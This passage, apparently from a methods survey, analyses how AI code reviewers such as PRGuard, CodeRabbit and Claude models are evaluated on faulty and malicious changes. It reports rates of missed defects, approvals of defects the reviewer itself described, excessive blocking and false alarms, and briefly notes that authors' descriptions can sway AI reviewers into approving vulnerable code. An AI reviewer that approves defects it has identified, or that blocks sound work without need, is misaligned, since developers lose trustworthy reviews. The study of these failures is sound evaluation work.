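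The comparison is weaker evidence for PRGuard than the totals make it seem. On the 19 cases from project histories, each reviewer identified 12 targets. PRGuard's whole lead comes from the 12 vulnerabilities that it had itself discovered when running on a different model, GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours the GPT-5.5 version and present the DeepSeek version as an independent run. But both versions use the same prompts and method of gathering code, so the selection probably helps the DeepSeek version too.

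### Blocks for the wrong reason

Wrong-reason blocks also occur on the project-history cases, where CodeRabbit blocked 14 changes and identified 12 targets. In an example from the newly discovered vulnerabilities, an automation platform added a way for users to resume a paused run by sending its identifier. The code never checks that the run belongs to the user's project, so a user with a valid identifier can resume another project's run and see its saved conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the change but cited an unrelated problem with how the browser displays secrets, and fixing that problem would leave the other project's data exposed.

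Six of CodeRabbit's eight wrong-reason blocks were in cases where a required protection was absent. In such cases the reviewer has to know that a check should be there, perhaps because a similar function has it. (Chen and colleagues class a deleted check, like the one in the weather service, as unsafe behaviour that is present, since the deletion is visible in the diff.)

CodeRabbit also did worse when the evidence lay outside the changed files. It identified 16 of the 24 targets that a reviewer could establish from the changed files alone, and none of the seven that required code from other files. Six of those seven also involve an absent protection, so the two difficulties overlap. But absence seems to matter even among the 24 targets that didn't require other files. CodeRabbit identified 13 of the 16 where the unsafe behaviour was present and three of the eight where a protection was absent.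 These proportions are rough because there are so few cases.

Letting a reviewer search freely doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent unrestricted access to the repository for seven malicious changes and ran it twice on each. Four of the changes could be judged from the files they touched, and Codex identified the target in three of them. For the other three, the decisive evidence was in code that played a similar role elsewhere in the project, with no call or import leading to it. Codex blocked these changes in four of six runs but never identified the target. With only seven hand-picked cases, these results can't give a general rate.

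The share of wrong-reason blocks varies widely between studies. It was a third of CodeRabbit's blocks here, but only about 4% of the rejections in Zhou's astrophysics code, where the defects were planted. The study by Shen and colleagues had 205 rejections of faulty patches, of which 146 named the target defect, 23 named part of it and 36 named something else.

A rejection in that last group may still be based on a real defect. Shen and colleagues had their coders separately examine the claims in 27 of the rejections, and 24 reported a real defect within the scope of the task, including five that named something other than the target. If a review reports a different defect that the policy also forbids, the evaluator should record it as a second target and regrade every review of that change. Otherwise a justified rejection will count against the reviewer.

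Chen and colleagues also ran both reviewers on six complete fixes that matched the project-history cases, and neither reviewer blocked any of them. They also compared the reviewers with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known vulnerability patterns. Its standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 malicious cases and identified none of the targets.

### Targets identified but not blocked

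The opposite mismatch appears most clearly in Pool B, the reversed fixes. PRGuard identified all 37 targets with either model but blocked only 26 of the changes with GPT-5.5 and 33 with DeepSeek. The table gives all of PRGuard's results except those for the 12 cases it had discovered. The last column counts complete fixes that it wrongly blocked.

| Cases | Model | Blocked | Identified | Supported with evidence | Attributable blocks | False alarms |
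|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project histories (19) | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Project histories (19) | DeepSeek | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Pool A, incomplete fixes (7) | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 7 |
| Pool A, incomplete fixes (7) | DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Pool B, reversed fixes (37) | GPT-5.5 | 26 | 37 | 26 | 26 | 3 of 37 |
| Pool B, reversed fixes (37) | DeepSeek | 33 | 37 | 34 | 33 | 3 of 37 |

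In Pool B, PRGuard described the vulnerability but didn't block the change in 11 cases with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. These counts are upper limits on documented approvals, because PRGuard can also comment without deciding, and the published scores combine comments with approvals.

The evidence scores suggest that when PRGuard didn't block a change, it was usually because the review lacked adequate evidence. With GPT-5.5, all 26 of its blocking reviews had adequate evidence and none of the other 11 did. PRGuard blocks a change only after a separate validation step confirms a vulnerability, so in those 11 cases it seems to have named the removed protection without establishing that the removal was dangerous. This differs from confirming a crash and calling it a nit. With DeepSeek, three of the four unblocked cases also lacked adequate evidence, but PRGuard didn't block the fourth even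 though its evidence was adequate.

A further experiment on the 19 project-history cases supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues gave PRGuard with GPT-5.5 only the diff, it identified 13 targets but blocked nine changes. With its full set of context and checks, it identified 14 and blocked 13, and the number of reviews with adequate evidence rose from six to 12. The additions increased blocks much more than identifications. With DeepSeek, both rose from ten to 12. The full version differs from the diff-only version in several ways, so the experiment can't show which addition caused these increases.

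All of these scores come from one review per case, and the verdicts varied more between runs than the descriptions did. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 44 reviews in Pools A and B, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 switched between blocking and not blocking in eight cases, but its identification score changed in only two. With DeepSeek, the verdict switched in 11 cases and the identification score changed in three. A case that counts as a documented approval on one run may therefore be a correct block on the next, even though the reviewer describes the same defect both times.

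## Calculating how often defects are missed and how often they are described and approved

After placing every review in the grid of outcomes, the evaluator can use the counts to calculate the naming rate, *d*, and the approval rate after naming, *a*. A third rate, the *approval rate without naming*, *u*, is the share of approvals among reviews of faulty changes that don't describe the target defect.

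### The formula

Every approval of a faulty change comes either from a review that describes the defect or from one that doesn't. Reviews that describe it make up a share *d* of the total, and a share *a* of them approve, so documented approvals are *d* × *a* of all faulty changes. The remaining reviews make up 1 − *d*, and a share *u* of them approve, so missed defects are (1 − *d*) × *u*. Adding the two gives the false acceptance rate:

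false acceptance = *d*·*a* + (1 − *d*)·*u*

For the invented reviewers Ash and Birch, the formula gives the 50% they share. Ash approved 50 of the 60 changes whose defect it didn't describe, so *u* is 50/60 and the sum is 0.40 × 0 + 0.60 × 50/60 = 0.50. Birch blocked every change whose defect it didn't describe, so *u* is 0 and the sum is 0.90 × 50/90 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.50.

A reviewer can miss the defect and still block the change, so *u* can be below 1. Every wrong-reason block lowers *u*, and so does a block whose review describes the defect only in part. For Birch, assuming that *u* is 1 would raise the calculated false acceptance rate from 50% to 60%.

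Better verdicts on described defects could lower the false acceptance rate by at most *d*·*a*, which is all 50 points for Birch and nothing for Ash. The formula can't predict the effect of changing one rate, because a reviewer that starts finding harder defects may also decide differently about them.

### Three models, 90 patches, 810 reviews

Shen and colleagues published the counts needed for all three rates. In November 2026 they had three Claude models review the same 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. From most to least expensive per review, the models were Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed each patch three times, once each at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting influences how much a model thinks, writes and uses tools before it answers. Opus typically produced about 1,700 more tokens (pieces of text) per review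 at high effort than at low effort.

The prompt, which the researchers drew from public review guides, included the blocking policy of failing a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. A reviewer's verdict therefore depends heavily on which defects it thinks matter. Sonnet and Haiku returned 15 malformed verdicts between them, which the researchers counted as failing the patch.

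All 90 patches had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers at first labelled 60 of them wrong because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests, and 30 correct because they passed both sets. After collecting the reviews, they rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. They relabelled eight patches as correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test was broken. They relabelled three patches as wrong because the official fix handled an input that the patch did not, although no test tried that input. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

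Changing labels after seeing the verdicts is risky, even under rules written before the rescoring. The correction changed the rates, lowering Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort from 55% to 45%, but it didn't change the outcome of any of the study's hypothesis tests.

Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main reviews began. Opus approved 37 of the 55 faulty patches at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high. High effort blocked 13 patches that low effort had approved, and the reverse happened once. Medium effort stayed within the 15-point margin the researchers had set for treating it as no worse than high, but it cost only 20% less, short of the 30% saving they had specified.

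The Sonnet and Haiku parts are exploratory because the researchers chose the final hypotheses after seeing the data. When effort was raised from low to high, Sonnet's approvals of faulty patches fell from 36 to 27 and Haiku's fell from 43 to 28. On the main test, Sonnet's decrease was just short of the study's threshold for statistical support.

The absolute rates may not carry over to private code, because these issues and their fixes are public. When Opus was given only the issue text, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that already appeared in the issue. Recalling the fixes doesn't seem to have helped it review. At high effort, it approved 57% of the faulty patches for issues whose fix it could fully recall, compared with 31% for issues whose fix it could only partly recall. These groups are small and may differ in difficulty.

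### What the 290 wrong approvals contained

Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers approved faulty patches 290 times. The coders found that 111 of these reviews named the defect, 64 named it in part and 115 did not name it. In a partial match, the review identifies the right condition or area of code but leaves out the consequence, so it does not count as a description under the three-part rule. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a different kind of partial match, in which a model states the symptom correctly but attributes it to missing logic when the code uses a wrong value.

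A second coding of the same 290 reviews recorded whether the reviewer raised any concern. The reviewer named a specific functional problem in 163 reviews, only hedged in 21, and raised no concern in 106. These groups don't match those in the first coding, because a specific concern may be about something other than the target defect. Conversely, 175 reviews named the defect at least in part under the first coding, so at least 12 of those did not count as raising a specific concern. Some may have described the behaviour without treating it as a problem.

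The researchers planned all of this coding after they knew the main results. Two of the models under test, Opus and Sonnet, did the coding, and no human checked it. The coding was blind to which model and effort setting had produced each review, but not to the fact that every patch in this part was faulty, which may have made the matching more lenient.

A human-checked sample would show how much this matters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a share measured by an imperfect model judge is generally biased, and that the correction needs two figures from cases that people have also judged. One is the judge's sensitivity, here the share of real descriptions that it recognizes. The other is its specificity, the share of non-descriptions that it correctly turns down. The corrected share is

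(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share of documented approvals is 111 out of 290, or 38%. If the coders' sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the corrected share would be about 35%. If specificity were only 80% and sensitivity stayed at 90%, it would be about 26%. These sensitivity and specificity values are hypothetical, since nobody has measured these coders against people, but even a modest tendency to see descriptions that aren't there would mean that many of the 111 were misclassified.

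### Working out the rates

Shen and colleagues did not calculate *d*, *a* or *u*. The rates below are new calculations from their published counts, with partial matches counted as not describing the defect.

At low effort, Opus blocked 18 of the 55 faulty patches and described the defect in 12 of those reviews. It approved the other 37 and described the defect in 11 of those reviews. In total, 23 reviews described the defect, so *d* = 23/55 and *a* = 11/23. Of the 32 reviews that did not, 26 approved the patch, so *u* = 26/32. The formula gives a false acceptance rate of 11/55 + 26/55 = 37/55, or 67%. At high effort, 36 reviews described the defect, and 14 of them approved the patch. Another 11 approved the patch without describing the defect, so the false acceptance rate is 14/55 + 11/55 = 25/55, or 45%.

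At low effort, Haiku described the defect in 21 reviews and still approved the change in 12 of them. It approved the change in 31 other reviews without describing the defect. At high effort, it described the defect in 33 reviews, approved the change in 16 of them, and approved it in 12 others without describing the defect.

| Reviewer and effort | Described, of 55 | Described and approved | Approved without describing | *d* | *a* | *u* | False acceptance |
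|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 23 | 11 | 26 | 42% | 48% | 81% | 67% |
| Opus, medium | 33 | 12 | 14 | 60% | 36% | 64% | 47% |
| Opus, high | 36 | 14 | 11 | 65% | 39% | 58% | 45% |
| Sonnet, low | 25 | 12 | 24 | 45% | 48% | 80% | 65% |
| Sonnet, medium | 27 | 9 | 24 | 49% | 33% | 86% | 60% |
| Sonnet, high | 34 | 12 | 15 | 62% | 35% | 71% | 49% |
| Haiku, low | 21 | 12 | 31 | 38% | 57% | 91% | 78% |
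| Haiku, medium | 25 | 13 | 22 | 45% | 52% | 73% | 64% |
| Haiku, high | 33 | 16 | 12 | 60% | 48% | 55% | 51% |

Setting *u* to 1 as a shortcut can greatly overstate the false acceptance rate. For Haiku at high effort, it would give 69% instead of the actual 51%, because Haiku blocked 10 patches without fully describing the defect.

From low to high effort, the number of times Opus approved a change without describing the defect fell by 15, while the number of times it described the defect and still approved rose by three. For Haiku, the first count fell by 19 and the second rose by four. For Sonnet, the first fell by nine and the second stayed at 12. In all three models, the entire net reduction in false acceptances therefore came from approvals that did not describe the defect. Approvals that did describe it made up 30% of Opus's false acceptances at low effort and 56% at high effort.

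For most of the patches they stopped approving, the reviewers blocked the change and described the defect. Blocks that described the defect rose from 12 to 22 for Opus and from 13 to 22 for Sonnet. Haiku did less well, because seven of its 15 additional blocks did not fully describe the defect.

Pooled over all nine settings, the strict rule, which leaves out partial matches, gives *d* = 52%, *a* = 43% and *u* = 75%. If partial matches count as descriptions, *d* rises to 69% and *a* to 51%, while *u* barely changes. The published counts don't split the 64 partly described approvals by setting, so low and high effort can only be compared under the strict rule.

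### How uncertain the rates are

With so few reviews behind each rate, the intervals are wide. The usual formula for a 95% interval takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it works poorly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 questions these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when every result is the same. When Opus repeated 20 high-effort reviews, for example, no verdict changed, and the usual formula would say that verdicts never change. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple shares, allows a true rate of change of up to 16%. Here are the Wilson intervals for the low and high settings:

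| Reviewer and effort | *d* | *a* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 30–55% | 29–67% | 65–91% |
| Opus, high | 52–77% | 25–55% | 36–77% |
| Haiku, low | 27–51% | 37–76% | 77–97% |
| Haiku, high | 47–72% | 33–65% | 35–73% |

The intervals for *a* overlap almost completely within each model, so the table doesn't establish that effort changed it.

Using all 55 patches as the denominator makes the comparison clearer. Opus's approvals that didn't describe the defect fell by 27 percentage points (interval 10 to 43), while its approvals that did describe it rose by five points (interval from a fall of 10 to a rise of 21). Haiku's approvals without a description fell by 35 points (16 to 50), and those with one rose by seven (from a fall of nine to a rise of 23). The data therefore support a real drop in approvals that didn't describe the defect. They show no drop in approvals that did, but they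 don't rule out a moderate one.

These intervals treat the low-effort and high-effort reviews as separate samples, although both cover the same patches. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval. That would require the code assigned to each review, which Shen and colleagues keep private.

### Nine reviews of a patch are not nine patches

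The 111 documented approvals are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each faulty patch appears nine times, once for each combination of model and effort setting. A single patch with a defect that is easy to notice and seems harmless could account for nine documented approvals. An interval that treats all 290 approvals as independent would count those nine as separate pieces of evidence.

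In an accompanying analysis, Shen and colleagues found that differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in whether reviewers caught faulty patches, while the reviewer's model and effort setting explained 5%.

In survey research, the *design effect* is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). Here *n* is the average number of reviews per patch, and ρ is the correlation between reviews of the same patch. If the 56% figure covers all nine settings, it implies a ρ of about 0.5. With nine reviews per patch, the design effect is then about 5, so the 495 reviews of faulty patches provide about as much information on the overall false acceptance rate as 99 independent reviews. The margin of error on that rate, which is 59%, grows from about 4 percentage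 points to about 10.

Running the same reviewer many times on the same patches doesn't solve this. Repeats give a better estimate of how the reviewer handles those patches, but no information about other patches. In Miller's worked example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance. Repeats are still useful for measuring how stable a verdict is, as they were for PRGuard.

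An evaluator with the full data can allow for clustering by resampling. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters at random, which here would mean drawing patches and taking all nine reviews of each. The evaluator recalculates the rates for each resample, and their spread gives the interval. This requires enough patches, and *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a common minimum. The Django set has 55 faulty patches, but only some had a review that described the defect, so the sample for *a* may fall below that minimum.

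### Why *a* can mislead when comparing reviewers

Sonnet at medium effort approved 33% of the patches whose defect it described, and Haiku at medium effort approved 52%. Each reviewer's *a* covers only the defects it described itself, and the two sets may differ, so Sonnet's lower *a* doesn't show that it makes better use of what it finds.

Suppose a test has 50 obvious crashes and 50 subtle errors, each of which must block the change. Two reviewers, Cedar and Elm, each approve 10% of the changes where they describe a crash, 60% of those where they describe a subtle error, and all changes whose defect they miss. Cedar describes 40 crashes and approves four of those changes. It also describes 10 subtle errors and approves six, so its *a* is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Elm describes 40 crashes and approves four, and describes 40 subtle errors and approves 24, so its *a* is 28 out of 80, or 35%.

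Elm differs from Cedar only in having found more of the hard defects, but this makes it look worse at deciding whether to approve a change. Its false acceptance rate is lower, at 48% against Cedar's 60%.

Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting cases by something the treatment can change. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) describes how this distorts comparisons even in a randomized experiment. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar problem in a social bias test that let models decline to answer. An extra stage of safety training seemed to raise the share of stereotyped answers, but it also changed which questions the model answered. The apparent rise was within the range the researchers would expect if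 the training had no effect on the answers themselves.

The same caution applies when comparing one model at two effort levels. From low to high effort, Opus's *a* fell from 48% to 39%, but it also described the defect in 13 more patches, and it may have been more willing to block those patches. The fall in *u* from 81% to 58% also partly reflects which reviews remain in the group. The number of patches Opus blocked without describing the defect hardly changed, from six at low effort to eight at high effort, but the number of reviews without a description dropped from 32 to 19.

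An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing *a* only on defects that both reviewers described, or by giving both reviewers the same confirmed findings in a hand-over test. The product *d*·*a* is also safer to compare, because its denominator is every faulty change in the test. It was 20% for Opus at low effort and 25% at high effort. But a reviewer can keep *d*·*a* low by finding few defects, so the evaluator needs to report *d* as well.

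### Did the task require the tested behaviour?

The main objection to these figures is that many of the 55 patches may not deserve to be blocked, because the stronger tests can require more than the task does. The procedure of Yu and colleagues includes a step to find and loosen tests tied too closely to the official fix, but it may miss some.

One of their examples is a Django issue requesting that the PostgreSQL client code pass the database password through an environment variable. The official fix also converts the password to text, but 25 patches by coding agents don't. These patches work for ordinary passwords but fail the new test, which supplies a password that isn't text. A reviewer could reasonably decide that the issue doesn't require the conversion.

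Overly strict tests are common in this source. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the original tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the task description didn't mention. All 90 Django patches had passed those original tests, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 55 labels are wrong, but it makes the objection plausible.

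Shen and colleagues tested the objection by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the behaviour was required for six patches, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. It did not judge the three patches relabelled as wrong, because they had no failing test.

| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Patches | Reviews | Approvals | Approval rate |
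|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 6 | 54 | 17 | 31% |
| Unclear | 14 | 126 | 70 | 56% |
| Not required | 32 | 288 | 188 | 65% |
| No failing test | 3 | 27 | 15 | 56% |

The reviewers approved least often where the issue required the behaviour, as one would expect if they were following the policy. But that group had only six patches, and their defects may have been easier to spot.

The objection could put all 111 documented approvals in doubt, because in each of the nine settings, approvals of "not required" patches outnumber documented approvals. The study doesn't report how many documented approvals fell in each group, but no more than 17 can concern the six patches where the coder was sure of the requirement. If documented approvals were spread across the groups in the same way as approvals in general, about six or seven would concern those six patches.

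The objection also weakens the finding that more effort reduces approvals of faulty patches. Opus avoided 12 such approvals by moving from low to high effort, but seven of them were of "not required" patches. For Sonnet the figure was six of nine, and for Haiku nine of 15. Some of the improvement the study reports may therefore come from reviewers becoming stricter than the task demanded. When Shen and colleagues left out the 32 patches, approvals still fell with effort in all three models, but none of the falls met the study's threshold for statistical support.

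However, the coding isn't conclusive. It came from a single run of Opus, one of the models under test, after the Opus results were in, and no person checked it. An Opus reviewer and an Opus coder may share the same mistaken view of what an issue requires. The coder's question was also narrower than the policy. The prompt tells reviewers to block for an unmet requirement *or* for a functional defect that matters, and a patch can have such a defect while meeting every requirement. The missing password conversion might count as one if real projects use passwords that aren't text.

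If the coders were accurate, the study shows that in 111 approvals the reviewer had already described the behaviour that made the patch count as faulty. The study can't establish how many of those approvals broke the blocking policy. To find out, someone would have to label all 55 patches against both parts of the policy. Those labels would also show how many of the apparent missed defects were ones the policy required reviewers to block.

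### False alarms belong beside both rates

All three rates in the formula are measured only on faulty changes, so a reviewer can improve *a* and *u* by blocking more often, without getting better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. When Haiku moved from low to medium effort, its false acceptance rate fell from 78% to 64% and its *a* from 57% to 52%, but its false alarms rose from two of the 35 sound patches to seven. The average of its success rates on faulty and sound patches was 58% at both settings.

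The false alarm rates are also uncertain because there are so few sound patches. The Wilson interval is 2–19% for two false alarms out of 35 and 10–36% for seven out of 35. Opus rejected two sound patches at every effort level and Sonnet rejected two or three, so their gains from effort did not come with a similar rise in false alarms.

*RTLReviewBench*, the benchmark of hardware designs, shows that a low false acceptance rate can be misleading. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs but raised false alarms on 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 3.5% of the faulty designs and raised false alarms on only 1.8% of the correct ones. Across the 12 reviewers tested, false alarms outnumbered false acceptances by more than five to one, the opposite of the pattern in the Django study. The two studies differ in many ways, including the kind of code and whether the reviewer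 could run it, so neither ratio applies to AI reviewers in general.

Instructions can also move a reviewer along this trade-off. OpenAI gave its Codex reviewers guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and found that reviewers that caught more real bugs also made more spurious comments.

Most of the false alarms in the Django study described real defects. Of the 27 rejections of sound patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has, five to a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and one to a real defect within it. Only one described a defect that doesn't occur, and the coders couldn't verify the other two. If the labels are correct, the reviewer's error in most of these cases was to treat a real defect as a reason to block the patch.

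A rule requiring reviewers to block every patch in which they describe a functional problem would eliminate most documented approvals, but it could also make them block more sound patches. Shen and colleagues coded only the approvals of faulty patches, so their results don't show how many of the 288 approvals of sound patches mention a functional problem and would therefore become blocks.

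## Finding out why a defect was missed, or described and approved

The rates from a test set measure how often a reviewer fails in each way, but two reviewers with the same rates may need different repairs. A reviewer may miss a defect because it never opens the file that would reveal it, or because it opens the file and doesn't recognize the problem. It may document a defect and still approve the change because it thought the defect was outside the task, for example, or because it suspected a defect but couldn't prove it. There is direct evidence for only some of these causes, so an evaluator will often need a further test before choosing a repair.

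### Why reviewers miss defects

The most detailed breakdown comes from MCR-Bench, the benchmark of multi-round reviews. Zheng and colleagues had four experienced programmers examine the defects that language models missed and sort them by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Share of missed defects |
|---|---|
| The model stopped tracking an unresolved defect from an earlier round | 25.1% |
| The defect depended on code in other files | 23.4% |
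| Seeing the defect required an understanding of what the code was meant to do | 22.3% |
| The model took a partial fix for a complete one | 15.2% |
| The model trusted the developer's claims without checking the code | 6.5% |
| Other | 7.5% |

The programmers inferred these causes from the errors, without changing a model's input to see whether it would then find the defect. About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern matters such as documentation, code structure and tests, so the shares may differ for bugs that change what a program does.

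The figure for other files is consistent with CodeRabbit's results on MALPR-BENCH, where CodeRabbit described none of the seven targets that required code from outside the changed files. If a reviewer can open files, an evaluator can check its log to see whether it opened the relevant one.

A missing check is harder to notice, because no line of the diff is wrong. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* gives an example from Django. Someone opened an issue asking whether a database filter should reject any value other than true or false. The coding agent's patch rejects values that are `not in (True, False)` and includes a new test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepts 1. The patch adds an explicit check in the right place, and the reviewer has to think of the missing case without any hint from the code.

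When reviewers saw only the patch, the small model Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in one set, and GPT-4.1 rejected just 27% of the faulty patches in that set. Giving reviewers a full record of the coding agent's work didn't solve the problem. The researchers then created 15 known omissions by removing one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. When they added a section to the prompt saying what was missing, GPT-4.1's rejection rate rose from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. Leaving that section empty did not produce this gain. Both models could therefore act on an omission once told about it, which suggests that they had difficulty finding it.

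Shallow review may explain some false acceptances when a reviewer works quickly, but in the Django study by Shen and colleagues, most of the faulty patches that Opus approved at low effort got through after at least some thinking. At that setting, Opus skipped its thinking stage in 18 of 90 reviews, approving the patch every time, and ran no tests in 23 of the 90. Of the 18 patches it approved without thinking, 12 were correct, and the other six made up only a small part of its 37 false acceptances.

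Reviewers in the same study may have made some errors because they remembered the official fixes, which are public. Language models that labelled the reviews flagged 107 of Opus's 270 as relying on memory of the official fix. Opus approved 71% of the faulty patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the rest. A reviewer that remembers a fix may accept any patch that resembles it. However, difficult patches could produce the same pattern, and no person checked the flags.

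### Concerns that need a judgement about purpose

Reading or running code can't settle some concerns about whether a change should be made at all. The best evidence on these concerns comes from agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work in a repository. No test can establish that a rule in such a file is necessary. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files and sorted the reviewers' comments into 16 kinds of concern.

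Formatting and structure accounted for 19% of AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of human reviewers' comments. Doubts about whether a rule or file should exist at all accounted for 0.2% of AI comments and 3.9% of human comments. One person, for example, asked whether the project really wanted AI agents to use a particular feature.

Yang and colleagues then ran three coding agents on 446 of the pull requests, with the full repository available, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns each one raised. OpenCode raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. Claude Code raised one of the 146 concerns that some content was trivial or had no value, and the other two agents raised none.

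Shallow review explains part of the difference between the agents. Codex wrote fewer than 600 characters in 141 of its 446 reviews, often dismissing the change in one sentence. But the other two wrote substantial reviews and did only slightly better. Sometimes an agent looked at the right place and drew the wrong conclusion. In one review, OpenCode praised how a file handled an old directory, but a human reviewer had pointed out that the directory did not exist.

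The test doesn't show that judgements about purpose alone caused the low score, because the agents also missed concerns they could have checked. They raised at most nine of 134 concerns about commands or links that wouldn't work, and at most two of 76 about formatting. Part of the low score must therefore have another cause, perhaps the requirement that an agent raise the same concern as a particular person. The contrast between human and AI comments is better evidence that AI reviewers seldom ask whether a change is needed. However, this evidence is about instruction files, and the agents may do better on ordinary code, where the issue usually states the purpose.

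### Why reviewers approve defects they have described

Shen and colleagues did not classify the reasons for the 111 documented approvals in the Django study, but their set-up makes two explanations unlikely. Each review was a single pass by one model, so no finding could get lost between rounds or between agents. The reviewers also never saw the messages of the coding agent that wrote the patch, so its account of the change could hardly have persuaded them. The remaining explanations are that the reviewers judged the defect to be outside the task, underrated its severity, lacked proof, or leaned towards approval in general.

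The evidence that reviewers judged defects to be outside the task is indirect. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could have described the defect and decided that the issue didn't ask for the tested behaviour. Approvals were more common where the issue may not have required that behaviour, but that count includes approvals that never mentioned the defect.

AI reviewers may approve defects they have described because they underrate the severity, but this is still conjecture. A reviewer that calls a crash a "nit" has plainly underrated it, yet none of the studies here measures how often this leads to an approval. The available evidence is of the opposite error, excessive strictness. When models on MCR-Bench reported defects that weren't there, 27.8% of the errors came from treating optional suggestions or speculative worries as real defects. This shows that models have trouble telling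 an improvement from a necessary fix.

### Suspicion without proof

A reviewer may describe a problem but still approve the change because it isn't sure the problem is real. The most direct evidence is that PRGuard, using GPT-5.5, identified 11 reversed fixes that it didn't block, and it lacked adequate evidence for all of them. However, PRGuard blocks only confirmed vulnerabilities, and other reviewers may not follow that rule.

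*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* tested how the form of the evidence affects the verdict. Six models reviewed the same 122 patches, 90 faulty and 32 acceptable. In one condition, they received an organized summary of the changed code and the task's requirements, with unchecked notes on what might be missing. In the other, they received the results of the project's official tests.

| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected, unchecked notes | Acceptable patches rejected, unchecked notes | Faulty patches rejected, test results | Acceptable patches rejected, test results |
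|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as faulty ones, and Llama rejected acceptable patches more often than faulty ones. The notes led the models to suspect defects but gave them little help in deciding which suspicions were right. With test results, five of the six models separated acceptable patches from faulty ones well, and two made no errors. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

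The official tests also determined which patches the researchers counted as faulty, so showing the reviewer their results nearly gave it the answer. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models will change their verdict when given decisive evidence. It doesn't show how many documented approvals come from a lack of proof, because the researchers scored only the verdicts, not whether the reviews described the defect.

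The Django reviews are consistent with the idea that proof of a defect may make a reviewer more likely to reject the patch. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, meaning a specific input with its output or a command with its result. But there is no matching count for the reviews that described a defect and still approved the patch, so it isn't clear whether they included reproductions less often.

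### An author's explanation

An author can describe a risky change as harmless, and a reviewer may accept this without checking. The programmers who sorted the MCR-Bench errors attributed 6.5% of missed defects to this kind of trust. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that a vulnerable change's description can influence whether an AI reviewer approves it, even when the code stays the same.

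So there is direct evidence that an author's account can affect the verdict. But it is still conjecture that the account leads reviewers to excuse defects they have described, because it can also affect the verdict by drawing their attention away from a defect.

### A general lean towards approval

Language models may also be inclined to approve whatever they judge. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues call this agreeableness in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They collected feedback that language models had written on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged it. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback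 (83.8%).

Agreeableness may not be the only cause of the low rejection rate. If 14 judges each rejected a quarter of the invalid feedback at random, a majority would reject no more than about 4% of it. In the study, a majority rejected 19.2%. The judges must have tended to reject the same items, which suggests that some errors were easy for most of them to see and others were hard. Jain and colleagues did not separate errors that a judge overlooked from errors that it noticed and excused. Their judges are also older models, and they assessed feedback on code rather than deciding whether to merge the code.

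Nor do all AI reviewers lean the same way, since those in *RTLReviewBench* erred mostly on the side of blocking.

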